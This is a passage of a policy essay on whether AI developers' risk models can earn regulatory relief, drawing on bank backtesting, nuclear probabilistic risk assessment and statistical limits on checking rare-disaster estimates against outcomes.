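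A company can sincerely rely on a bad risk model, so passing the use test doesn't mean the model is accurate. The test is also weaker for AI developers than for insurers, because an insurer that underestimates flood risk eventually pays for the damage itself.

### What carries over to AI

AI regulators could borrow several features of the bank rules even without data on disasters. They could publish the pass mark and the consequences of failure in advance, which would improve on the EU Code's unspecified "sufficiently wide safety margin". They could also require a period of successful predictions before granting relief, and count missing results as failures.

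They could also backtest some parts of an AI developer's risk model. To check the 90% figure, outside testers could make 250 realistic attempts to get forbidden help from the AI model. If the figure is right, about 25 attempts should succeed. Suppose the developer keeps its relief only if 33 or fewer succeed. Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts would fail this test about 4% of the time, while those that stop 80% would pass less than 1% of the time. Safeguards that stop 85% would still pass about 24% of the time, even though they would put the added damage at $6 million, above the developer's $5 million limit. This test is better than the one banks have, at least if the testers are as skilled and persistent as real criminals.

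The other steps could have tests like the attribution test. For example, the developer could predict how often people using the AI model will break into a realistic copy of a hospital network, and testers could then measure how often they do. Comparing the two can reveal that the risk model leaves out something important, such as the AI model's ability to find the backups by itself.

But testers can't measure how many criminals will attack or how much damage they will do. The developer's risk model predicts 1.4 successful attacks a year, including those that would happen anyway, so one year's count would be weak evidence of whether the prediction was right. A bank gets about 250 results a year. AI developers also release new models so often that a year of results might cover several of them. A regulator might have to judge the developer's method by its predictions for a series of AI models,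 and allow for the possibility that the latest one is different.

Failures are also harder to repair. When a bank's risk model fails a backtest, staff can trace the problem to a particular part, such as out-of-date market data. *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math* argues that failures in large language models can't be traced this way. The hospital developer could find the faulty step in its risk model, but it might not know why its AI model had started to give criminals more help.

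Capital also protects depositors when the estimate is wrong, because the bank can use it to pay for any kind of loss. An outside test of an AI model gives no such protection after an attack. The 1996 rules also built a large margin for error into a bank's relief by multiplying even a successful risk model's estimate by three. If a regulator tripled the hospital developer's $4 million estimate to $12 million, the developer would have to take the outside test.

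The worst AI harms are more like the extreme loan losses that banks try to estimate than like daily trading losses. Many borrowers tend to default in the same recession, so thousands of loans may provide only a few independent tests of how bad a crisis could be. The Basel rules for banks' own credit risk models aim to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000, and no bank has nearly enough data to check that directly.

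## Relief for rare disasters: the example of nuclear power

A bank finds out every trading day whether its losses stayed within its estimate, but the owner of a nuclear plant may run it for forty years without seeing the accident it most needs to predict, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still grants relief based partly on risk models for such accidents. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using these models more widely, in part to remove unnecessary burdens on plant owners.

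### From a power cut to a damaged core

The nuclear industry models risk using probabilistic risk assessments. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a fire, and work out what else would have to go wrong to damage the reactor's core. They set out the possible sequences in an event tree.

Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 25 years on average (all figures here are made up). The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps giving off heat, so the plant has to keep cooling it. Two diesel generators can run the cooling pumps, and there is a 0.5% chance that neither works. If both fail, the plant depends on a steam-driven pump, which fails 10% of the time. If this pump works, the operators have eight hours to restore power, and they fail in 5% of cases. If it doesn't, they have one hour and fail half the time.

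| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Power back in time? | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | 0.0398 | Safe |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | 0.000171 | Safe |
| Both fail | Works | No | 0.000009 | Core damage |
| Both fail | Fails | Yes | 0.00001 | Safe |
| Both fail | Fails | No | 0.00001 | Core damage |

The two rows that end in core damage add up to 0.000019 per year, or about once in 53,000 years. The engineers repeat this calculation for every other starting event. If the other events add 0.000031 per year, the plant's total core damage frequency is 0.00005 per year, or once in 20,000 years.

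Analysts can estimate most of these inputs without observing a meltdown, because grids fail fairly often and plants test their generators regularly. Combining them is harder. If each generator fails 2% of the time and the failures are independent, both will fail 0.04% of the time, and the estimated frequency of meltdowns caused by power cuts drops from 19 in a million to about 1.5 in a million. But bad fuel or a flood can disable both generators at once. The 2011 tsunami disabled almost all the generators at Fukushima.

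### What a low number can earn

NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how an owner can use a risk model to support a change to the conditions of its licence. The guide isn't binding, but it describes what NRC staff will accept. The main figure is the increase in core damage frequency that the change would cause:

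| Increase per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without needing the plant's total frequency |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers it only if the total is below 100 in a million |
| More than 10 in a million | Would not normally consider it |

A parallel set of limits, ten times stricter, covers large releases of radioactive material that happen before people nearby can get to safety.

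Say our plant is allowed to run for only three days while one generator is under repair, and the owner wants fourteen. The longer repairs would raise the chance of neither generator being available from 0.5% to 0.6%. That would add 3.8 in a million to the core damage frequency and bring the total to about 54 in a million, so the NRC would consider the request.

The owner must show that its methods and data are good enough for the decision and that reasonable alternative assumptions wouldn't change the result. If the grid might fail three times as often as the owner assumes, the increase could be 11.4 in a million, which is over the limit. The NRC deliberately keeps the boundaries between the bands imprecise and looks harder at requests near them. It also tracks the combined effect of successive changes, so an owner can't get a large increase approved in small pieces.

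#### What the number can't replace

Besides having a low enough risk estimate, the change must comply with the existing rules unless the owner is asking for an exemption, preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. Like the output floor for banks, these conditions limit how much relief a good result from a risk model can earn.

Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. The NRC values it because it works even against failures that nobody foresaw and that the risk model therefore omits. An owner that wanted to replace a generator with a procedure for wheeling in a portable one would have to justify relying on staff instead of built-in equipment, even if the calculated risk hardly rose.

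The safety margin is the gap between what equipment has to withstand and what it can withstand. Under the guide, the plant should still meet the engineering standards or approved alternatives. It should also meet the safety criteria behind its licence, unless the owner proposes revised criteria that leave enough room for errors in the analysis and data.

After approval, the owner has to check that the equipment performs as well as the analysis assumed, and find the cause if it doesn't. When the analysis is more uncertain, the NRC expects the owner to introduce the change gradually. The owner doesn't have to send in the monitoring results, but it should keep them at the plant for inspectors.

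The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases in risk while still protecting the public adequately. It chose not to because of the uncertainties and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry. It also admits that these models cannot assess some contributions to risk, such as how well a company is run.

### How the NRC judges the risk model

The NRC relies mostly on peer reviewers to examine each plant's risk model in detail. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), an owner can build its model to a standard that engineering societies have agreed on and have peer reviewers check it against that standard. NRC staff can then focus on the model's key assumptions and the problems the reviewers found, without needing to review the whole model in depth.

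The standard sets different levels of detail and realism for different uses. Current good practice is enough for most applications, but a decision that relies heavily on the risk model may need more. Standards and guidance also take time to develop. In August 2026, the NRC reissued *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, its guide for reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant, but still only for trial use.

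This arrangement saves the regulator a lot of work, which would appeal to AI regulators with few staff. But peer reviewers can only tell whether a model follows what the profession considers good practice. If the whole profession has overlooked something, a model that also overlooks it will pass. AI doesn't yet have an equivalent standard, so reviewers of the hospital developer's risk model would have to rely more on their own opinions.

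### Lighter rules for less important equipment

Nuclear rules traditionally divide equipment into "safety-related" and everything else, and require expensive special treatment for safety-related equipment. Risk models showed that some safety-related equipment hardly affects risk, while some other equipment affects it a great deal. Since 2004, section 50.69 of the NRC's rules has let owners take this into account.

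Under eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, safety-related equipment of low safety significance can be exempt from special requirements, including those for quality assurance, testing and maintenance. The plant's owner first needs the NRC to approve its method of sorting equipment, which must include a peer-reviewed risk model. The owner can then sort the equipment itself, using a panel of experts who know the plant. It has to sort whole systems, so it can't pick only the parts it wants to stop testing.

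The equipment must still be able to do its job in an emergency, and the owner must inspect it periodically. The owner must also compare the results with the failure rates it assumed when it justified the relief. If it assumed that a type of valve fails once in 500 tests and the valves fail once in 100, it must change how it sorts or treats them as necessary. This comparison backtests one input to the risk model without waiting for an accident. The owner must review the whole arrangement at least once every two refuelling outages.

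The relief makes oversight harder because it also lifts the normal requirements to report certain events to the NRC. The regulator may therefore hear less about failures of the equipment in question, and inspectors have to make up for this by looking at the plant's own records.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Several of the resulting changes would give risk models more influence. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell 2026) describes a new optional licensing route for commercial reactors, approved in March 2026. Risk assessment is central to safety classification and emergency planning under this route, but mostly plays a supporting role under the older ones.

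In July 2026, the NRC proposed a larger package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Plant owners can already make some changes without permission if the changes do not cause a "more than minimal increase" in certain risks, and the proposal would let them use quantitative risk results to show this. They could also change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for testing their methods and measuring the uncertainty. The NRC's chairman said he aimed to have the Commission review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

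At the same time, the NRC's capacity to check the results is shrinking. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that in November the NRC published a rule narrowing the work of its independent safety committee, which will no longer automatically review licence renewals. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". This is risky because a regulator that relies more on owners' risk models needs more people who can find the mistakes in them.

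### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The simplest way to check the models is to count meltdowns. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, reports 11 core meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years (years of operation added up across all reactors), or one per 1,300, and compares this with predictions of one per 10,000 to 100,000.

Chance alone can hardly explain a gap this large. The count probably includes the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima separately. If so, counting them as one accident leaves nine. If the true rate were one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect 1.44 accidents, and the probability of nine or more would be about 1 in 50,000.

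But which accidents to count is a matter of judgement. Accidents in early experimental reactors and in the Soviet design used at Chernobyl are weak evidence about a modern American plant. If we count only commercial reactors cooled by ordinary water, little remains besides Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima. If these reactors had run for a total of 10,000 years, a true rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years would produce two or more accidents 26% of the time, so the record would be unsurprising. A rate of one per 100,000 would do so only about 0.5% of the time. A narrower count can therefore make the record consistent with the less optimistic predictions, but not with the most optimistic ones.

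The estimated probability also depends on what counts as an accident. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) finds a 14% chance that five randomly chosen years include an accident at level 7, the top of the international scale, and a 67% chance that they include one at level 4 or above.

Defenders of the models can fairly reply that old accidents are weak evidence about newer plants, but the evidence that designs have improved comes partly from the same kind of model that is in dispute. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), for example, uses risk assessments to show the improvement from one generation to the next. In *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, cites one manufacturer's estimate of a core-damage accident every 1.6 million years and another's of one every two million. No fleet will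 soon have run long enough to confirm such figures.

In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) think that risk assessment has developed substantially but has defects, especially when used to estimate a plant's overall risk. They think it works best alongside statistics from experience. A model that underestimates overall risk by a factor of ten could still be useful for deciding which pump to fix first.

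Relief is more sensitive to such errors. If our plant's model underestimated every sequence tenfold, the longer repairs would actually add 38 in a million, far above the limit. If the missing risk came entirely from sequences that don't involve the generators, the increase of 3.8 in a million would be right, but the plant's total risk would be too high for the NRC to consider it. In either case, the NRC would reject the request if it knew the true risk. Because it can't know, it has to rely on the other layers of protection to limit the harm if it grants relief wrongly.

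### Learning from near misses

Regulators can learn from accidents that almost happened. Since 1979, the NRC has used its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to look for events at US plants that could have been steps towards a meltdown. Its analysts enter what went wrong into a risk model and calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. They count an event as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000.

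Suppose our plant loses grid power and both generators fail, but the steam-driven pump works and power returns after two hours. Nobody is hurt, and the plant's safety record stays clean. But according to the event tree, a plant that has lost the grid and both generators has a 9.5% chance of core damage (90% × 5% + 10% × 50%), so this plant was much closer to disaster than its record suggests.

Regulators can also use near misses to test the earlier steps of a risk model. Our model predicts that a plant will lose the grid and both generators once in 5,000 years. If a group of similar plants had three such events in 1,000 reactor-years, when the model predicted 0.2, the model would almost certainly be wrong, and the regulator could withdraw the relief before a meltdown.

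The 9.5% still depends on the model's figures for the steps that didn't fail, so a precursor analysis can have the same gaps as the model. Analysts also can't find a precursor unless somebody notices the event and reports it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had been eating into the reactor's steel lid for years. It had made a large hole, where only a thin inner lining was left to hold in the pressure.

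### Which of these conditions AI meets

Nuclear plants change slowly, so a risk model built this year will still describe much the same plant in ten years, and the NRC expects the owner to keep the risk model up to date. A developer, by contrast, may replace an AI model within months or retrain it after release. Even for reactors, the NRC doesn't assume that similar designs are equally safe. In October 2026, it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse data from government demonstration reactors but requires them to identify any differences from the commercial plant that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

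Failure data are easier to collect for AI than for nuclear power, at least for some components. Testers can try to get past an AI model's safeguards thousands of times, far more often than anyone can test a diesel generator. But safeguards, unlike generators, face criminals who look for new ways around them and share the ones that work, so common causes of failure are especially important. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes a trick that defeats the hospital developer's safeguards for a whole year. If that happened, the AI model would add $40 million in damage instead of $4 million. The expected added damage is therefore $7.6 million (90% × 4 + 10% × 40), above the developer's $5 million limit.

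Near misses should be common in AI too. An attempt to use a model to plan a ransomware attack on a hospital might be blocked, or it might get past the developer's safeguards but the attack itself might fail. Either event could help test the risk model, as a generator failure does at a nuclear plant. Developers have records of what their models were asked to do, but a regulator would need a common definition of a near miss and a rule requiring developers to report them. The incident rules in California and the EU focus on more serious events.

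The biggest difference is that the NRC stations its own inspectors at operating plants, where they can check whether a generator has been out of service for longer than assumed in the risk model. None of the AI rules described so far puts a regulator's inspectors on site at a developer.

An owner that gets relief under the nuclear rules therefore still has independent people checking its work. The hospital developer wants relief from the outside test, which may be the only independent check before release. A regulator that followed the NRC's example would be more willing to keep that test and relax other duties, such as by letting the developer update some of its paperwork less often.

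## Whether a model of rare disasters can be checked against outcomes

A developer's risk model can earn relief only if somebody can test it. Banks compare their risk estimates with about 250 days of results a year. A developer that predicts one disaster in 10,000 years has no similar set of results, and a record without disasters is consistent with a risk far higher than the developer claims.

### How much a clean record proves

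Suppose each trial has the same chance p of a disaster and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out any p that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains is called the 95% upper limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

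If a developer claims that its AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, 3/n must fall to 1/10,000, which takes 30,000 system-years without a disaster. A system-year is one AI model in use for one year. A hundred equally risky AI models would need 300 years to reach that total. A limit of 1 in 100,000, which supporters of strict rules have suggested for biological weapons, would take ten times as long.

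Even an honest developer would usually fail this test. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster in those 30,000 system-years would be 95%. For a 90% chance of no disasters, the AI model's risk would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

Real records will be much shorter. If 20 AI models are each used for two years without a disaster, the upper limit on the annual risk after these 40 system-years is about 7%. The chance of such a clean record is 99.6% if the annual risk is 1 in 10,000 and 67% if it is 1 in 100, so the record barely helps us tell the two apart. A single disaster would be much more informative, because a claimed risk of 1 in 10,000 gives only a 0.4% chance of one in 40 system-years. Outcomes can therefore quickly discredit a claim of very low risk but can't confirm it in any useful amount of time.

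### The driverless car calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

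If one person dies during testing, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far longer. For cars that are 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. For cars that are 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles.

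*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because the formula above doesn't use the normal distribution. It hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, because a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to work well.

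Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies can't show self-driving cars are safe through test driving alone. They recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as results come in. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release a model to a small group of users first. This would limit the damage from common failures and reveal many of them, but it would add very few system-years of evidence about rare ones.

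### Why AI records are worth less than they seem

The formula treats every trial as independent, but copies of the same AI model have the same weaknesses. If 1,000 hospitals use one model for a year without a disaster, a developer might count 1,000 system-years and report an upper limit of 0.3%. But if the only route to disaster is a flaw that somebody either discovers that year or doesn't, the 1,000 hospitals amount to one trial, and the upper limit is 95%.

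The formula also assumes that p is the same in every trial, so it applies only while the system stays unchanged. Developers often replace an AI model within months. Six months of use without a disaster rules out only a rate above six disasters a year (3 ÷ 0.5).

A developer could add the records of its earlier AI models, but this is safe only if those models were at least as dangerous as the new one, and newer AI models are usually more capable. Suppose a developer has released ten AI models, each in use for the same length of time and each twice as risky as the one before. If it pools their clean records as though all ten were equally risky, its calculated upper limit on the newest model's risk will be five times too low.

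Finally, somebody has to notice the disasters and trace them to the AI model. If investigators trace only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

### Testing each step separately

A risk model breaks a disaster into steps, and each step is much more likely than the whole chain. Suppose an attack has five steps and the developer estimates a 10% chance of success at each, so the whole attack would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. Checking that figure directly would take about 300,000 failed attempts in a row. But testers could try each step 25 times, for a total of 125 attempts, and accept the 10% estimate for a step if they succeed no more than five times. An accurate estimate would pass 97% of the time. If the true chance were 30%, the estimate would pass 19% of the time.

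The estimate for each step has to be accurate because errors multiply. If the attack has five steps and the true chance of success at each is 30%, it succeeds about once in 410 attempts. If every estimate is off by a factor of three in the same direction, the final figure is off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

The five tests would almost certainly catch errors this large, since all five estimates would pass less than 0.1% of the time. They would often miss smaller errors. If the true chance is 15% at every step, the attack is 7.6 times as likely as the developer thinks, yet all five estimates pass 41% of the time. A developer whose estimates are all correct, on the other hand, fails at least one test 16% of the time. More attempts at each step would make both kinds of mistake less common.

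Some errors cancel out. If each estimate is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, and the errors are independent, there is a 19% chance that the developer underestimates the whole chain by a factor of 27 or more. That is still too high for a regulator to rely on errors cancelling out, especially as the same experts often estimate every step and may make the same mistake each time.

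Testers can also underestimate how often attacks succeed by recruiting new people for each step. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 40% of the time, while the rest always fail. Tests on a fresh group at each step would show a 20% success rate, which implies that 0.032% of five-step attacks succeed. But everyone who gets past the first step is skilled, so 0.51% of attacks succeed, 16 times as many. Testers can avoid this error by taking the same people through the whole chain.

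Murray and colleagues discuss a related problem in safety cases, where high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. With ten independent claims, each 95% certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. They accept that their own method partly shares this problem, but think that giving a range for each estimate can still support confident conclusions.

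### Counting near misses

Observed harm may fit several risk models equally well. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, in which the same number of reported cases could come from many infections that doctors mostly miss or from fewer infections that they mostly detect. Collecting more reports of the same kind doesn't settle which explanation is right.

One successful ransomware attack a year could come from 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success each, or from ten with a 10% chance. If an AI model then leads criminals to make 50 more attempts a year at the same success rate, we should expect half an extra successful attack a year in the first case and five in the second.

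Records of failed attempts would show which case we are in, but they are hard to get. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that attackers publish little about their failures and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

Near misses can also shorten the wait for evidence. If one near miss in 200 becomes a disaster, a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year implies a near miss about once every 50 years. Checking that rate takes 150 system-years without a near miss, while checking the disaster rate directly takes 30,000 without a disaster. But the regulator then has to rely on the one-in-200 figure. If the true figure is one in 20, the same record of near misses implies a risk ten times higher.

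Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggests judging driverless cars by crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone. By his reading of the RAND figures, about a million miles would be enough, or a year of ordinary driving for 100 cars. This is a sensible way to find bad cars early. But if driverless cars crashed half as often as human-driven cars and each crash were three times as likely to kill, they would look safer on this measure while causing 50% more deaths.

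The definition of a near miss matters too. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but Kalra and Paddock give an estimate of 382 when unreported crashes are included. A company that recorded every bump could therefore appear twice as dangerous as human drivers while having the same crash rate. A regulator that simply compared numbers of near misses would be unfair in the same way to an AI developer that monitored thoroughly and had a careless rival.

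### Scoring forecasts of commoner events

A regulator could also test how well the developer forecasts more common events. The hospital developer might estimate the chance that outside testers will get past a specific safeguard within a month, or that its next AI model will solve a specific hacking exercise. It would file each forecast with the regulator before anyone knew the answer.

Suppose it gives each of these events a 10% chance and they really happen 20% of the time. The number of forecasts needed to expose this, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% chance of wrongly failing an accurate developer, is roughly

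n = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69

With 70 forecasts, the regulator could fail the developer if 12 or more of the forecast events happened. A developer with accurate forecasts would have a 4% chance of failing, while one whose events happen 20% of the time would have a 77% chance.

Forecasts will usually have different probabilities, so the regulator would need a score that can combine them. The Brier score takes the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), squares it, and averages over all forecasts, so a lower score is better. For events that happen 20% of the time, a developer that says 20% should average 0.16, and one that says 10% should average 0.17. A developer gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, but the difference is small, which is another reason to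 collect many forecasts.

The regulator should choose the questions, since a developer could otherwise improve its score by including dozens of easy ones. It should also spread them over several AI models. If results for the same AI model have a correlation of 0.2, 70 forecasts split evenly among seven models provide only about as much information as 25 independent forecasts.

Forecasts of rare events still can't be tested against outcomes, because the test would need too many cases. It takes about 800 cases to tell a stated probability of 1% from a true one of 2%, and about 80,000 to tell 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000. A good record on common events shows that the developer's staff think carefully about probabilities and don't routinely understate them. They could still be badly wrong about a disaster that depends on things they never had to forecast, such as how many criminal groups will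 want to cause it. A bad record is more useful to the regulator, because a developer that misjudges monthly tests of its own safeguards has given little reason to trust its forecasts of rarer events.

### Combining a clean record with other evidence

The 3/n limit uses only the record. A regulator may also have peer reviews, tests of each step and information about how the developer built the system. Engineers who assess critical software, such as the programs that shut down nuclear reactors, have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference for combining this other evidence with the record.

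Ordinary Bayesian methods start with a probability for every possible level of risk, which nobody can give convincingly for a new system. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the risk is no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. It then assumes whatever is least favourable to the developer about the rest. If θ is the initial confidence that the risk is at most a, the confidence that it is at most some higher limit b after n clean trials is at least

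θ(1 − a)ⁿ / [θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% of the probability falls just above b, where a clean record does the least to rule it out.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A regulator that starts with 90% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 needs about 8,300 disaster-free system-years to become 95% confident that the risk is within the limit. One that starts with 80% confidence needs 17,300. Both figures are well below 30,000 but still unattainable, and 40 disaster-free system-years would raise the first regulator's confidence only from 90% to 90.03%. Nearly all of the regulator's confidence therefore comes from its initial judgement, and if that judgement comes from the developer's own risk model, the regulator is using the model to confirm itself.

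The method is more helpful for a less ambitious question. Suppose a regulator is 90% confident that an AI model can't cause a certain disaster at all, because it lacks the ability. Before the model has any operating record, the chance of a disaster next year could be as high as 10%. After 40 system-years without one, the chance is at most about 0.1%, because a large risk would probably have led to a disaster by then. This could support a short waiver for an AI model that isn't changing, but not for the next model, which may have the ability its predecessor lacked.

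### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box*, a paper from April 2026, proposes a statistical certificate that a tester can produce without waiting for failures. A regulator first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The tester then gives the AI many slightly altered versions of the same input and records the AI's confidence in its strongest wrong answer each time.

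For example, an AI system might recognise a pedestrian in every altered photograph but give the answer "shadow" an average confidence of 10%. If these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, a score of 50% is five standard deviations above the average, and the chance of reaching it is about 1 in 3.5 million. The tester can estimate that chance from a few hundred photographs without seeing a mistake.

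The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, to get an upper bound on the failure rate. The AI system gets the certificate only if this bound is no higher than the regulator's limit. The certificate guarantees, at a chosen level of confidence, that the failure rate is within the limit under the specified conditions.

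This guarantee depends heavily on the scores following a bell curve. The tester checks this with a standard test and can rescale the scores if they don't fit. But the failure rate depends on the far end of the curve, and the scores from a few hundred photographs fall mostly in the middle. The paper cites a comparison in which the method came within 1% of the exact answers for small neural networks used to prevent aircraft collisions. That is encouraging for common failures, but a regulator can learn little from it about whether the method is accurate for failures as rare as one in a billion.

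One in a billion per hour is the limit in the paper's case study, an automatic emergency braking system for cars. The regulator would divide this limit between glare, scratched lenses and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. The case study is a proof of concept and reports no measured failure rate. Measuring one would be difficult, because Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

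photographs for a margin of t and an error probability of α. If we treat the limit as one failure per billion photographs for simplicity, use the whole limit as the margin and set α at 1%, this comes to 2.3 billion billion photographs. The zero-event calculation at the same confidence needs 4.6 billion. The paper acknowledges that the inequality is very cautious and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

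The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, unfair treatment or conditions outside the specified range. Language models' scores often don't follow a bell curve when the tester adds typing errors. In one such test, the formal guarantee no longer applied, although the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth.

The exclusion of attacks rules out this method for the hospital developer. The certificate might show that the developer's AI model rarely starts helping criminals because of an accidental typo, but criminals will deliberately search for wording that works. The method is better suited to braking systems and other products that mostly face accidents. For those products, one advantage over a record of years without incidents is that a tester can repeat the sampling whenever the developer updates the system.

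### When experts stand in for outcomes

The most detailed AI risk models rely on expert opinion because there are so few outcomes to learn from. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the same explanation and expresses the hope that tests and experiments will gradually replace some of the opinion. The paper comes from SaferAI, where Murray and most of his colleagues work.

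In the SaferAI method, experts link benchmark results to each step of an attack. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks because experiments with people are expensive, apply to only one AI model, and soon go out of date.

A December 2025 paper presented nine risk models for cyber attacks, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to give estimates, and nine agreed. One ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used human experts only for that scenario and had a language model play five imaginary experts for the others.

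In the one scenario where the team could compare human experts with the language model, their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. But the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. A developer could therefore lower its estimated risk considerably by choosing which of the two to use.

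The ranges are wide even when the experts are all simulated. These are some of the estimates for the ransomware scenario, assuming that attackers have full access to the best AI systems of October 2025:

| Part of the risk model | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 18% | 93% |
| Running malicious code | 10% | 92% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 18% | 95% |
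| Number of criminal groups | 4 | 58 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $1.84 million |

Attackers would complete the first three steps 0.3% of the time if all three were at the low end of their ranges, and 81% of the time if all three were at the high end. Both extremes are unlikely, so the overall range is narrower. Still, a developer that reported only the middle of such a range would hide most of what its regulator needs to know.

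In two of the nine risk models, AI reduced the estimated total risk. The team gives two reasons. The simulated experts thought clumsy AI tools might slow skilled attackers down. The second reason is an artifact of the method. The experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

The team compared part of its work with real outcomes. For the case without AI, it assumes ten groups each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million in damage per success, for a total of $102 million a year. Scaling the assumed income up to all ransomware criminals gives about $600 million in ransoms, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This is a useful check for gross errors, but the result would be the same with twice as many attacks and half the success rate.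 It also doesn't test the estimated effect of AI.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Its risk models assume that attackers get past an AI system's safeguards, so a developer that wanted credit for its safeguards would have to add its own estimate of how likely attackers are to get past them. For now, the models are more useful for choosing which steps testers should measure.

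### What outcomes can show for each kind of harm

Cyber attacks are common enough for outcomes to provide some check on a risk model. The hospital developer predicts 1.4 successful attacks a year if its safeguards stop 90% of attempts. If they stop only half, the expected number is three. Over six years, the expected totals are 8.4 and 18. A regulator that rejected the estimate after 14 or more attacks would reject an accurate one 5% of the time, and would fail to notice that the safeguards stop only half of attempts 14% of the time. But six years is much longer than most AI models stay in use, and the number of attacks could change for reasons unrelated to AI. Yearly attack figures are therefore better for checking risk models of the whole industry than for deciding one developer's request. They also can't verify the estimated chance of a single attack that cripples hospitals nationwide.

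For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. If the world had gone 30 years without a major attack, the limit would be about 10% a year. The limit on the risk with AI is far weaker, because AI has been able to help attackers for only a small part of that time. Two years without an attack rule out only a rate above 1.5 attacks a year. Nobody can ethically test the last steps of an attack, so most of the evidence has to come from the early steps, for example from experiments in which novices try harmless laboratory work with and without AI.

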